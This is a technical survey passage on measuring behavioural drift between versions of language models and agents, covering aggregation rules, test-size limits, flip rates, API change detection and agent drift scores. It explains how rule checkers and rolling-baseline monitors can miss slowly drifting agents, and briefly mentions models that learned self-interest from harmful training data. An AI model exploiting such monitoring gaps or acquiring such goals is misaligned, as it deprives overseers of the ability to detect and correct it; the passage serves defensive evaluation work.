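The guarantees for EPIC and STARC concern reward functions in decision processes. A utility function fitted to a language model assigns numbers to outcomes described in a sentence, with no states, actions or transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues note that, for single choices, setting one outcome's utility to zero and fixing the overall scale is analogous to the first two steps of STARC, but they stress that the analogy isn't exact.

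For single choices, a simple guarantee does hold. Let $U$ be the baseline utility function, scaled so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, and let $V$ be the later function, with a zero point and unit that make it comparable. Suppose $V$ rates gamble $q$ at least as highly as gamble $p$, and both functions value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Then

$$U(p)-U(q)\le\big[U(p)-V(p)\big]+\big[V(q)-U(q)\big]\le 2\max_o|U(o)-V(o)|,$$

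where the maximum is over all outcomes $o$. If no outcome's utility has moved by more than 0.05, a model that chooses by $V$ gives up at most 0.10 of the baseline's range in any one choice.

This applies to a real model only if three conditions hold. First, the model has to value gambles at their average utility, and Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models come closer to doing so. Second, it has to act on its fitted utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that fitted utilities affected the quality of a model's work. Third, the tested outcomes and contexts have to cover those the model meets in use, much as EPIC's bound requires its coverage distribution to include the transitions that policies make.

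For multi-step work, the evaluator would also need to describe the task as a decision process. Mazeika and colleagues made a small start with 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to what the endings implied. But the scenarios had no actions, so they could not show whether a model would choose a good policy.

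The alternative is to infer a reward function from what a model does as an agent. This requires an assumption about how its actions follow from its goals, for example that it nearly always picks the best action. Skalse and Abate warn that such assumptions are never entirely correct and that even a slight error might badly distort the inferred rewards. If a later version pursued the same goal but planned further ahead, an evaluator who assumed a fixed planning horizon could mistake this for a change of goal.

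## From many inputs to one number: averages, tails and worst cases

A test on 1,000 inputs gives 1,000 distances between the baseline and the later version. The evaluator has to combine them to reach a decision, and the rule for combining them often matters as much as the choice of distance at each input.

### Ways to combine the inputs

- The traffic-weighted average gives each input a weight equal to its share of real requests.
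- A high quantile is a level that only a small share of inputs exceed. At most 1% of inputs lie above the 99th percentile.
- The mean of the worst few per cent averages the distances of only those inputs that changed most.
- The maximum is the largest distance on any tested input.
- Separate figures apply one of these rules within each topic or user group and leave the groups uncombined.

Suppose 1,000 inputs have equal weight. A spread-out update produces a total variation (TV) of 0.02 on every input, while a concentrated update produces a TV of 1 on 20 inputs and leaves the other 980 unchanged.

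| Rule | Spread-out update | Concentrated update |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 95th percentile | 0.02 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.02 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.02 | 1 |

TV limits how much the rate of any kind of answer can change, so a service with a million requests a day would see at most 20,000 more refusals a day after either update. But the spread-out update barely changes the answers to any one question, while the concentrated update completely replaces the answers to 20 questions.

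A quantile can miss large changes that affect only a small share of inputs. The 95th percentile of the concentrated update is zero because the 20 changed inputs are only 2% of the test. Quantiles can also violate the triangle inequality. If one update changes 0.8% of inputs completely and the next changes a different 0.8%, the 99th percentile is 0 for each update and 1 for the two together. The mean of the worst few per cent has neither problem, so it is usually the better summary of the tail.

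Tail measures are more sensitive to noise than averages. Suppose an unchanged model refuses each of 1,000 inputs half the time, and the evaluator estimates every refusal rate on two dates, using 100 runs each time. The average gap between the two estimates will be about 0.06, but the largest will be about 0.24.

Reporting a separate average for each group of inputs helps when the evaluator can guess where drift might concentrate. If 40 of the 1,000 inputs concern drug doses and include all 20 that changed, the average is 0.5 for dose questions and 0 for everything else. Splitting the inputs also makes each sample smaller and false alarms more likely. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, at least one alarm will go off 64% of the time even if the model hasn't changed.

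Some dangerous changes produce only a small distance under every rule. Suppose an update gives every request a 0.03% chance of a harmful answer that the baseline never gave. The average, the 99th percentile and the maximum are all 0.0003, yet 10,000 requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one such answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this probability the aggregate risk and finds that it can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. For harms where one occurrence is too many, the evaluator should also estimate how many to expect at the scale of the deployment.

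### The same two curves under different traffic

In the running example, moving the midpoint of the refusal curve from 5 to 5.5 lowers the refusal probability at grade 5.25 by 0.124. The change in the average refusal rate depends on how the requests are distributed across grades. If they are spread evenly from grade 0 to grade 2, the average falls from 2.1% to 1.3%. If they are spread evenly from grade 4 to grade 6, it falls from 50% to 39%.

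Both figures are correct for their own traffic, but the 0.8-point figure would be a poor guide to what happens when someone asks a borderline question.

### What a finite test can rule out

None of these rules covers inputs that the evaluator didn't test. Suppose an update changes the model's behaviour on a share $s$ of traffic. A test of $n$ inputs drawn independently from that traffic misses every affected request with probability $(1-s)^n$. If the test finds no change, the evaluator can reject, at 95% confidence, any $s$ that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. For 300 inputs, the limit is

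$$s = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01.$$

So up to about 1% of traffic could still be affected, which is 10,000 requests a day for a service that handles a million. The limit is approximately $3/n$ for $n$ inputs, so ruling out a change on one request in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inputs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) similarly notes that an event that never occurs in 200 simulation runs could still have a true rate of up to 0.018. This limit is slightly above $3/200$ because it comes from a two-sided interval.

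The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions may give little more information than 30 independent inputs, for which the limit is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator would notice a change on any affected input. If the test detects the change on only half of the affected inputs, the limit doubles to 2%. Hand-written inputs give no limit on the share of traffic affected, because they aren't a sample of traffic.

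The maximum over tested inputs can also be lower than the maximum over all inputs, and a small average does not rule out a large maximum. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the second point in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, using a context that occurs with probability $p$. The KL divergence between the two versions is 1 in that context and 0 everywhere else, so the average is $p$, which can be arbitrarily small while the maximum stays at 1.

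Jones and colleagues try to forecast the worst case among many queries from a smaller test. For each query, they measure the probability that the model produces a given harmful output. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. They found that $-\ln Q(n)$ tends to fall as a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ divides it by roughly the same factor. Suppose $-\ln Q(n)$ is 8 at $n = 100$ and 4 at $n = 1{,}000$, so that $Q(n)$ is 0.03% and 1.8%. The forecast for $-\ln Q(n)$ is then 2 at $n = 10{,}000$ and 1 at $n = 100{,}000$, which gives probabilities of 14% and 37%. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore indicate a serious problem at a larger scale even when its worst result is about 2%.

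When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. This accuracy is useful for deciding whether to investigate, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a drift bound. The forecasts depend on only the ten riskiest queries in the test, and they assume that future queries come from the same source, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model. The method also estimates the risk of one version at a time, so an evaluator measuring drift would have to compare forecasts from two dates, each with its own error.

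### Drift over many steps

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, such as searching files or running commands, where each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Small changes at each step can add up to a large change over a whole run. Let a state be everything the agent has seen and done, and suppose the TV between the two versions' next actions is at most $d$ at every state. Then the TV between whole runs of $H$ steps has a simple upper limit.

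The proof runs the two versions side by side, a technique called coupling that *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses to compare policies in reinforcement learning. Two distributions with a TV of $d$ overlap by $1-d$, so it is possible to draw from both at once in a way that gives the same result with probability $1-d$. Start both versions in the same state. With probability at least $1-d$, they take the same action. If the environment then responds in the same way to both, they are in the same state again and the argument repeats. The probability that they still agree after $H$ steps is at least $(1-d)^H$. The two versions can differ in the probability of an event only through runs in which they disagreed at some step, so

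$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{whole runs})\le 1-(1-d)^H.$$

With $d=0.01$ and $H=50$, the limit is 0.39. With 500 steps it is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing.

As with tokens in a text, how fast the distance grows depends on the kind of change. If the agent has a 1% chance at every step of taking an action that the baseline never took, the TV over 50 steps reaches the limit of 0.39. If the agent chooses between the same two options at every step and the probability of one rises from 50% to 51%, the TV per step is again 0.01, but the TV over 50 steps is only about 0.056.

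*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for independent steps, the TV between whole runs lies between $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$ and $\sum_i d_i$, up to constant factors and with both limits capped at 1, where $d_i$ is the TV at step $i$. For 50 steps with a TV of 0.01 each, these limits are 0.07 and 0.50. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) shows that no formula based only on the TV at each step can give a much narrower range, because the gap between the best lower and upper limits must grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

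KL divergence can sometimes give a tighter limit. If the KL at every state is at most $\delta$, adding it over the $H$ steps and applying Pinsker's inequality shows that the TV between whole runs is at most $\sqrt{H\delta/2}$. This limit is 0.07 for the shift from 50% to 51% and 0.50 for the new action. Both limits are valid, so an evaluator who can compute both should use the smaller.

The limit of $1-(1-d)^H$ is also loose because it treats every state as the worst one. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the sum of the TVs at each step, averaged over the baseline's runs. This averaged sum also limits the TV between whole runs, because the chance that the versions first disagree at a given step is no greater than the average TV there. Suppose the versions differ at only one decision, which one baseline run in ten reaches, and the TV there is 0.2.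 The worst-state limit for 50 steps is then almost 1, but the averaged limit is 0.02. An evaluator can estimate the averaged limit by replaying recorded baseline runs and comparing the two versions' next actions at each step.

A large TV between runs does not necessarily mean worse results, because an agent can correct its mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) considers an agent that follows its rules at each step with probability 0.99. Over 100 steps, it has a 37% chance of never breaking a rule. If it repairs 95% of its violations, it has at least a 95% chance of finishing with no unrepaired violations.

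The 37% assumes that violations occur independently, but real failures tend to cluster. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj had one copy of a Mistral model pass its work to another copy on 6,000 retail and financial tasks. The copies passed their checks 61% and 63% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would have passed on 38% of tasks, but both passed on 60%. Multiplying success rates therefore made the chain look riskier than it was. Assuming independence would make a backup system, which fails only if both copies do, look safer than it is. Both copies would be expected to fail on 15% of tasks, but both failed on 36%.

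### Scores that add different kinds of drift

Some monitoring tools combine different kinds of measurement as well as different inputs. In the framework of *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a contract lists the rules an agent must follow, such as spending limits or a ban on revealing personal data, and software checks them at every step. The drift score is

$$D = 0.6\,D_{\text{compliance}} + 0.4\,D_{\text{distributional}}.$$

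The compliance part is the weighted share of rules the agent is breaking. The distributional part is the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between the agent's recent mix of actions and its mix in a reference session where it followed the rules. The divergence is measured in bits, so it ranges from 0 to 1, as the compliance part does.

A single number is useful because someone has to act on it. Bhardwaj proposes one threshold for more frequent monitoring and a higher one for intervention. The number's two parts also complement each other, because the compliance part rises only after the agent breaks a rule, while the agent's mix of actions may change earlier.

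But a single score can't show which kind of drift has occurred. If the contract has ten equally weighted rules, breaking one adds 0.06 to the score. An agent that breaks no rules but raises its use of one tool from 10% to 50% of its actions also scores about 0.06. If it then returned to its old mix of actions and began revealing personal data, the score would hardly change.

The weights also misrepresent how much each part matters. JS divergence is very small for moderate changes, so doubling the use of a tool from 10% to 20% of actions adds only 0.006, a tenth of the effect of one broken rule. The early warning is therefore easy to miss unless the threshold is very low. Bhardwaj reports that contracts kept drift below 0.27 in tests. With the default weights, a score of 0.27 could mean that the agent is breaking 45% of its rules, or that it is breaking none but its actions have changed drastically.

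The compliance part also measures distance from perfect behaviour, not from the baseline. An agent that broke one rule in ten at the baseline and still does would score 0.06 even though it has not drifted. There is also little evidence for the default weights of 0.6 and 0.4, since the experiments in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* concern joint failures and reliability guarantees, not the weights.

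The framework has ways around some of these problems. It treats any violation of a hard rule as a breach of contract, whatever the score. Bhardwaj also defines separate figures that show whether drift comes from broken rules or from a changed mix of actions. However, the framework feeds the drift score into a broader reliability index with a weight of 0.25, so a change in the mix of actions counts for only 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 of the total.

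Weights learned from data are less arbitrary, but a weighted index can still miss failures. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in a small Qwen model as it repeatedly revised its own answers. Its index uses weights fitted to human judgements of drift: 0.38 for changes in meaning, 0.29 for changes in the distribution of outputs, 0.21 for structure and 0.12 for vocabulary. On questions that test truthfulness, the index averaged 0.354, below the alarm threshold of 0.44, while separate checks recorded 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. An evaluator who needs a single alarm can avoid weights by setting a limit for each kind of drift and acting when any limit is exceeded.

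## Matching the distance to the use

Different distances can rank the same two updates in opposite orders, so an evaluator needs a reason for choosing one. The most useful starting point is the loss they want to avoid, such as wrong answers reaching customers or an agent misusing its tools. They can then look for a distance that bounds or predicts that loss.

### Starting from the loss

Let $\ell(y)$ be the loss from answer $y$, and let $d(y,y')$ be the distance between two answers. The loss is Lipschitz if similar answers have similar losses, which means that for some constant $L$, the losses from two answers never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them. The average loss under the baseline $p$ and the later version $q$ then satisfies

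$$\Big|\sum_y p(y)\,\ell(y)-\sum_y q(y)\,\ell(y)\Big|\le L\,W(p,q),$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Turning $p$ into $q$ means moving probability between answers, and moving it a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Ld$. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance*, use this fact to limit how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data, but it holds for any two distributions.

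Suppose compliance costs a company nothing, a hedged answer costs \$2 in staff time and a refusal costs \$5. If the evaluator places these answers at 0, 1 and 2, the largest increase between neighbouring answers is the \$3 from hedging to refusing, so $L$ is 3. The earlier update with more refusals had a Wasserstein distance of 0.08, which limits the rise in average cost to \$0.24 per answer. The actual rise is \$0.19. If the evaluator instead places the answers at their costs (0, 2 and 5), $L$ is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.19, the same as the actual rise in dollars.

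If any two different answers count as one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation (TV) and $L$ becomes the range of the loss, here \$5. The update's TV of 0.05 then gives a limit of \$0.25, which is slightly looser but covers every loss with the same range. KL divergence limits the loss only by limiting TV. Above about 1.6 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, is tighter than Pinsker's, but at 3 nats it still allows a TV of 0.97.

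An evaluator who can measure the loss directly should do so. In the example, comparing the average loss before and after the update is simpler than computing any distance. Distances are useful when the possible losses are too numerous, too rare or too expensive to measure.

A proven limit holds for any update but is often far above the actual loss. A relationship found by experiment, for instance between a distance and the number of decisions that change, can be much more accurate, though it may fail for kinds of update that nobody has tried.

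### Detecting any change

A business that tested one version of a model may only want to know whether the API still serves that version. Any systematic difference matters, because it could make the old test results out of date. The business therefore wants the most sensitive distance it can practically compute every hour.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token of output. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values vary between identical requests, so they repeat the request, average each token's log-probability at each date, and take the mean absolute difference between the two dates' averages. To test whether noise could explain the difference, they shuffle the responses from both dates into two random groups many times and recompute it. If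 very few shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, the system has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered copies of five small open models. The alterations ranged from one step of fine-tuning on a single conversation to the removal of all the weights. The AUC, a standard measure of detection, is the probability that an altered copy produces a larger difference than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5.

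| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | \$0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | \$332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers | 0.670 | \$146 |

The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and changes the model far less per step.

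Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 live endpoints (models as served by particular providers) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of them affected models with public weights. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor method that needs only the model's text. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response.

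Suppose only two tokens are possible, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between their log-probabilities at temperature 1. At temperature $T$, the leading token has probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

If two tokens are tied, each has a probability of 50% at any temperature above zero. Suppose an update opens a gap of 0.01 between their logits. At temperature 1, the favoured token's probability rises to 50.25%, a change too slight to notice in a small sample. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a model that used to choose each token half the time now almost always chooses the same one. If the gap had been 1 before the update, the model would have chosen the same token before and after, and the test would not have detected the change.

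Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and server noise produce enough of them to use. The evaluator finds these border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that receive more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one on 78% of 131 live endpoints. They store 50 answers to each border input, later send five of the inputs three times each, and average the TV between old and new answers. On altered copies of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 for \$2.20 a year, while the best older text-only method reached 0.88 for \$67 a year.

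In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the provider redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters.

This sensitivity makes the distance useless for judging how important a change is. One step of fine-tuning can raise the TV on a border input to 0.5, while replacing the whole model can raise it to at most 1. The evaluator also chose the inputs for their instability, and users are unlikely to send them. One of the 37 suspected changes altered only the text of the tokens and left their probabilities the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. An update that only shortened answers, however, might leave the first token unchanged and go undetected. Both methods are best used as a lightweight check that prompts a fuller measurement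 when it detects a change.

### Keeping the same decisions

Some systems depend on the model making the same choices as before. A company may store answers for reuse, or run software tests that expect a particular output. For these systems, the loss is the number of decisions that change, which the flip rate measures directly.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for a distance between models because it can stay almost the same while many answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with quantised copies, whose weights take up fewer bits. Accuracy on seven tests changed by no more than about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Setting some of a Llama 2 model's weights to zero or removing its last few layers also increased flips while barely changing accuracy. Quantisation changes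 the probabilities slightly, which can swap two nearly tied options, and near-ties are more common among wrong answers. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers to a general-knowledge exam changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became correct, which offset much of the loss in accuracy.

Counting flips requires access to both versions. An evaluator who has only a published distance has to estimate flips from it, and *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measures how well this works. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The nine kinds of alteration included quantisation, pruning (setting some weights to zero), removing whole layers and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text, taken from five collections, and compared their next-token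 probabilities at every position. A position counted as a flip if the most likely token differed.

The median ratio of flip rate to average TV per token was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. We can therefore read an average TV of 0.05 as a change in about 5% of next-token decisions, without fitting a constant to convert one to the other.

A simplified case shows why the ratio is close to 1. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, with a gap of $g$ between their log-probabilities. Let gaps of every size be equally common, with density $\rho$, and let the alteration move each gap by a small amount $\delta$, up or down with equal chance. A position flips only if its gap is smaller than $\delta$ and moves down, so the flip rate is $\rho\delta/2$. The leading token's probability is $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, and it changes by about $\delta\,\sigma'(g)$. The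 average TV is therefore

$$\rho\delta\int_0^\infty\sigma'(g)\,dg=\rho\delta\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\frac{\rho\delta}{2},$$

which equals the flip rate. In real models large gaps are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that these two effects nearly cancel.

#### Why KL converts badly

For a given model and collection of text, the flip rate is close to a constant times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. This is because an alteration that moves log-probabilities by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but increases KL in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The constant ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 combinations of model and text, so an average KL of 0.01 nats could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of decisions change.

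Most of this fourfold variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose KL is 0.01 at every position in one text, while in a second text it is 0.1 at a tenth of the positions and zero elsewhere. The average KL is 0.01 in both. But the number of flips depends on the square root of KL at each position, which averages 0.10 in the first text and 0.032 in the second, so the first has about three times as many flips.

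School maths problems resemble the uneven text, because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain and a few carry most of the divergence. Encyclopedia text is closer to the even one. Felicio separates the conversion into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{flips}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}=\frac{\text{flips}}{\mathrm{TV}}\times\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{\text{mean of }\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}}\times\frac{\text{mean of }\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_t}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

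Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence at position $t$, while KL and TV without a subscript are averages over positions. The middle factor varied only from 0.44 to 0.51. The last factor, which measures the effect of averaging, ranged from 0.31 to 0.82 and accounted for 70% of the variation in the conversion on a logarithmic scale. TV needs no square root, so averaging it doesn't cause this problem. The Hellinger distance would also avoid most of the problem if averaged token by token, but published reports rarely include it.

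Felicio then tested whether each distance correctly ranked pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. For pairs drawn from different models and texts, KL misranked 10.8% and TV misranked 1.3%. For pairs that shared a model and a text, KL misranked only 0.2%. An evaluator who always compares against the same baseline on the same inputs can therefore use KL to rank updates, but has to find the conversion factor before using KL to estimate how many decisions changed.

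#### Where the predictions failed

Felicio registered two sets of predictions before generating the data to test them. The first concerned Python code, a new kind of text for eight of the original models. Flips per unit of TV stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight, well inside a generous registered range of 0.76 to 1.29. The square-root relationship also held. Three more detailed predictions about KL did badly:

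- Calculating the conversion factor from the unevenness of the divergence missed its 15% tolerance for five models.
- The middle factor left its expected range for four models.
- For all eight models, at least one kind of alteration strayed more than 5.5% from the common KL curve. This test was very strict, since only 38% of the original results would have passed it.

The second set covered three models from outside the study and included compressed versions that people use. The flip ratio stayed within the earlier range for 37 of 38 of these versions. But on code its median fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio used the ratio from one collection of text to predict flips on another, the median error was 9.5–15.6% with TV and 34–53% with KL. Even with TV, the error for Mistral-Nemo exceeded the registered limit of 10%.

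The ratio need not be near 1. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, swapping them flips the decision with a TV of only 0.002. An update that did this everywhere would change every decision. Felicio proves that a flip requires a TV of at least half the gap between the top two probabilities, but the resulting upper bound on the flip rate was typically about six times the rate that compression produced.

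The ratio is near 1 because compression disturbs a model's outputs much as random noise would. Fine-tuning pushes them in a particular direction, and Felicio warns that the ratio needs checking for fine-tuned models. This warning is relevant to drift because providers' updates usually involve further training. An evaluator should count flips on the actual task whenever both versions of the model are available, and use TV when they have only a reported figure.

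Even a direct count of flips has two weaknesses. Felicio made both models read the same text, but in use a single changed token can change the rest of an answer. The flip rate also doesn't show which flips matter. Two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B had the same KL from the original on maths problems, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same flip rate, yet one lost 33.3 points of accuracy on those problems and the other gained 4.8.

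### Keeping abilities

Testing an ability at both dates is the direct way to check whether a model has kept it. Nobody can test every ability, so a distance that predicted declines in untested abilities would be useful, particularly to a company that fine-tunes a model for one job and wants to know which other abilities the fine-tuning has damaged.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose measuring distance by the forward KL divergence on inputs from the new task. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use. Some copies learned by imitating example answers, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. At the same skill on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities and had a smaller KL divergence from the original model.

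Shenfeld and colleagues needed many training runs to compare possible predictors, so they used a small three-layer network. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each predictor explained in a quadratic fit.

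| Quantity, measured on the digits | Share explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| TV | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |

Measures of weight change explained between 0.34 and 0.58 of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labelling of the digits would keep KL lowest, and trained a copy to imitate it. This copy forgot less than the copies trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that KL matters more than the training method. In the language models, however, forward KL explained only 0.71 of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and they have no explanation for why a larger KL on the new task should damage old skills.

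Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the idea in a different setting. They trained models on invented news stories or biomedical texts containing new facts, and measured the average KL per token on that material. They correlated KL with the drop in two existing abilities, so a positive correlation means that a larger KL went with more forgetting.

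| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six training runs. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero, and none of these does. But the three negative correlations are hard to reconcile with the earlier language-model result, because the upper ends of their 95% intervals lie between 0.47 and 0.61, and the earlier $R^2$ of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. One possible reason for the difference is that biomedical training generally caused less forgetting, so there was less for KL to predict.

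Padmanabhan and colleagues had more success in predicting which abilities would suffer. Models tended to lose the abilities they had gained in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at 0.83 to 0.98 for three of their four models and at 0.56 for the fourth. When they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on the news stories, its maths score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 and its instruction-following score from 80.7 to 65.8. Its score on a set of general reasoning tasks, which post-training had improved much less, fell only from 53.7 to 52.3.

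An evaluator should therefore test the important abilities separately, starting with those that came from post-training, and use forward KL as a warning sign for the rest. Forward KL is most reliable for comparing several training runs on the same task. It is less useful to customers of a closed model, who rarely know what the provider trained on and may not be able to see the model's output probabilities.

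### Keeping safety-related tendencies

The loss in this use is a rise in harmful behaviour, such as helping with an attack or encouraging a delusion. The most suitable measure is the change in the rate of each kind of harmful answer, on inputs chosen to provoke it. If a judge sorts the answers into categories, the total variation distance (TV) over those categories bounds the change in every rate. This choice is based on the loss, not on experiments comparing distances like those of Felicio and of Shenfeld and colleagues.

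The direction of a change matters more here than for other uses. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, for example, caused a very large drift on hard mental-health conversations, but it made the model much safer in them. The evaluator should keep the sign of each change and set a stricter limit for deterioration than for improvement. The evaluator should still check unexpected improvements, because a model that refuses everything would also score well on a test for harmful answers.

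Measuring drift in rare harms also requires a ratio. Suppose the rate of dangerous answers rises from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. The TV is 0.0009 and the forward KL is 0.0007 nats, so both look negligible. But a service that receives a million such requests a day would go from 100 dangerous answers to 1,000. An evaluator who reports the rates and their ratio will notice the increase if the test is large enough to estimate them.

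Opposite changes on different topics can cancel out in an overall rate, so the evaluator should compute the change for each topic separately and include a tail measure for the inputs on which behaviour changed most. The topics should extend beyond the subject of the update, since a test of medical answers alone would have missed the self-interest that Kaplan's models learned from harmful medical advice.

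Targeted measures cover only the tendencies someone thought to test. A general distance on ordinary traffic, such as TV or KL, can detect other changes, but it can't show whether they are harmful. The two pruned Gemma models had equal divergences and opposite changes in accuracy, and the same could happen with safety.

### Keeping an agent's pattern of actions

Companies often control agents with rules that software checks before each action, such as a ban on deleting files. An agent can obey every rule and still behave very differently from the version the company approved. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, proves that such checks cannot in general separate approved behaviour from drifted behaviour. The proof is that if a rule applies only to single actions, any run of permitted actions passes, whether or not it matches the agent's original pattern.

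Fernandez illustrates this with a simulated agent that has six tools. At first, 75% of its actions use safe tools such as reading, 20% use tools that write or send data, and 5% use risky ones. Over 250 steps, the mix shifts to 15%, 75% and 10%, but the rule checker reports no violations. It also reports none in a second simulation, where the agent keeps roughly the same mix of tools but passes work down longer and longer chains of other agents, or when both simulations run for 1,000 steps.

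These zeros were guaranteed, because the forbidden tools were not among the six available and the chains never reached the permitted limit. Fernandez also ran the drift through a real agent framework, but replaced the language model with random tool choices drawn from set probabilities. The work shows that silent drift is possible, but not how often real agents drift this way.

Fernandez's remedy is to record the agent's mix of actions at approval and measure the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence of its later mix from that record. JS makes sense for agents because it stays finite when a new action appears, yet increases sharply. Suppose an agent starts using a new tool for 1% of its actions. The JS divergence is 0.0035 nats, about 70 times as large as when the share of a familiar tool rises from 50% to 51%. The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases.

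The record has to stay frozen. Fernandez compared a frozen record with a detector that measured the agent against its own recent history. In the tool simulation, that detector's score peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270 because the recent history had come to include the drifted behaviour. Such a detector might never flag an agent that changed slowly enough.

The complete score in Fernandez's system adds the average risk of the tools and the length of the delegation chains to the JS divergence. This let it detect the longer chains, which tool frequencies alone would miss. But in the tool simulation, the score was already 0.154 before any drift and rose to only 0.217 by the end, with an alarm threshold of 0.20. This is partly because the risk component measures how risky the tools are, not how much their use has changed.

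A frequency count also ignores the order and the targets of actions. An agent that reads a customer file and then sends an email has the same counts as one that sends the email first, and a message to a stranger counts the same as a message to a colleague. The evaluator can recover some of this by counting pairs of successive actions or by splitting "send email" into internal and external messages, but this takes more data. The mix of actions also depends on the work, so the comparison should use a fixed set of tasks or reweight the results to the original mix of tasks. The rule checks are still necessary, because a single forbidden action can be disastrous and barely change any frequency.

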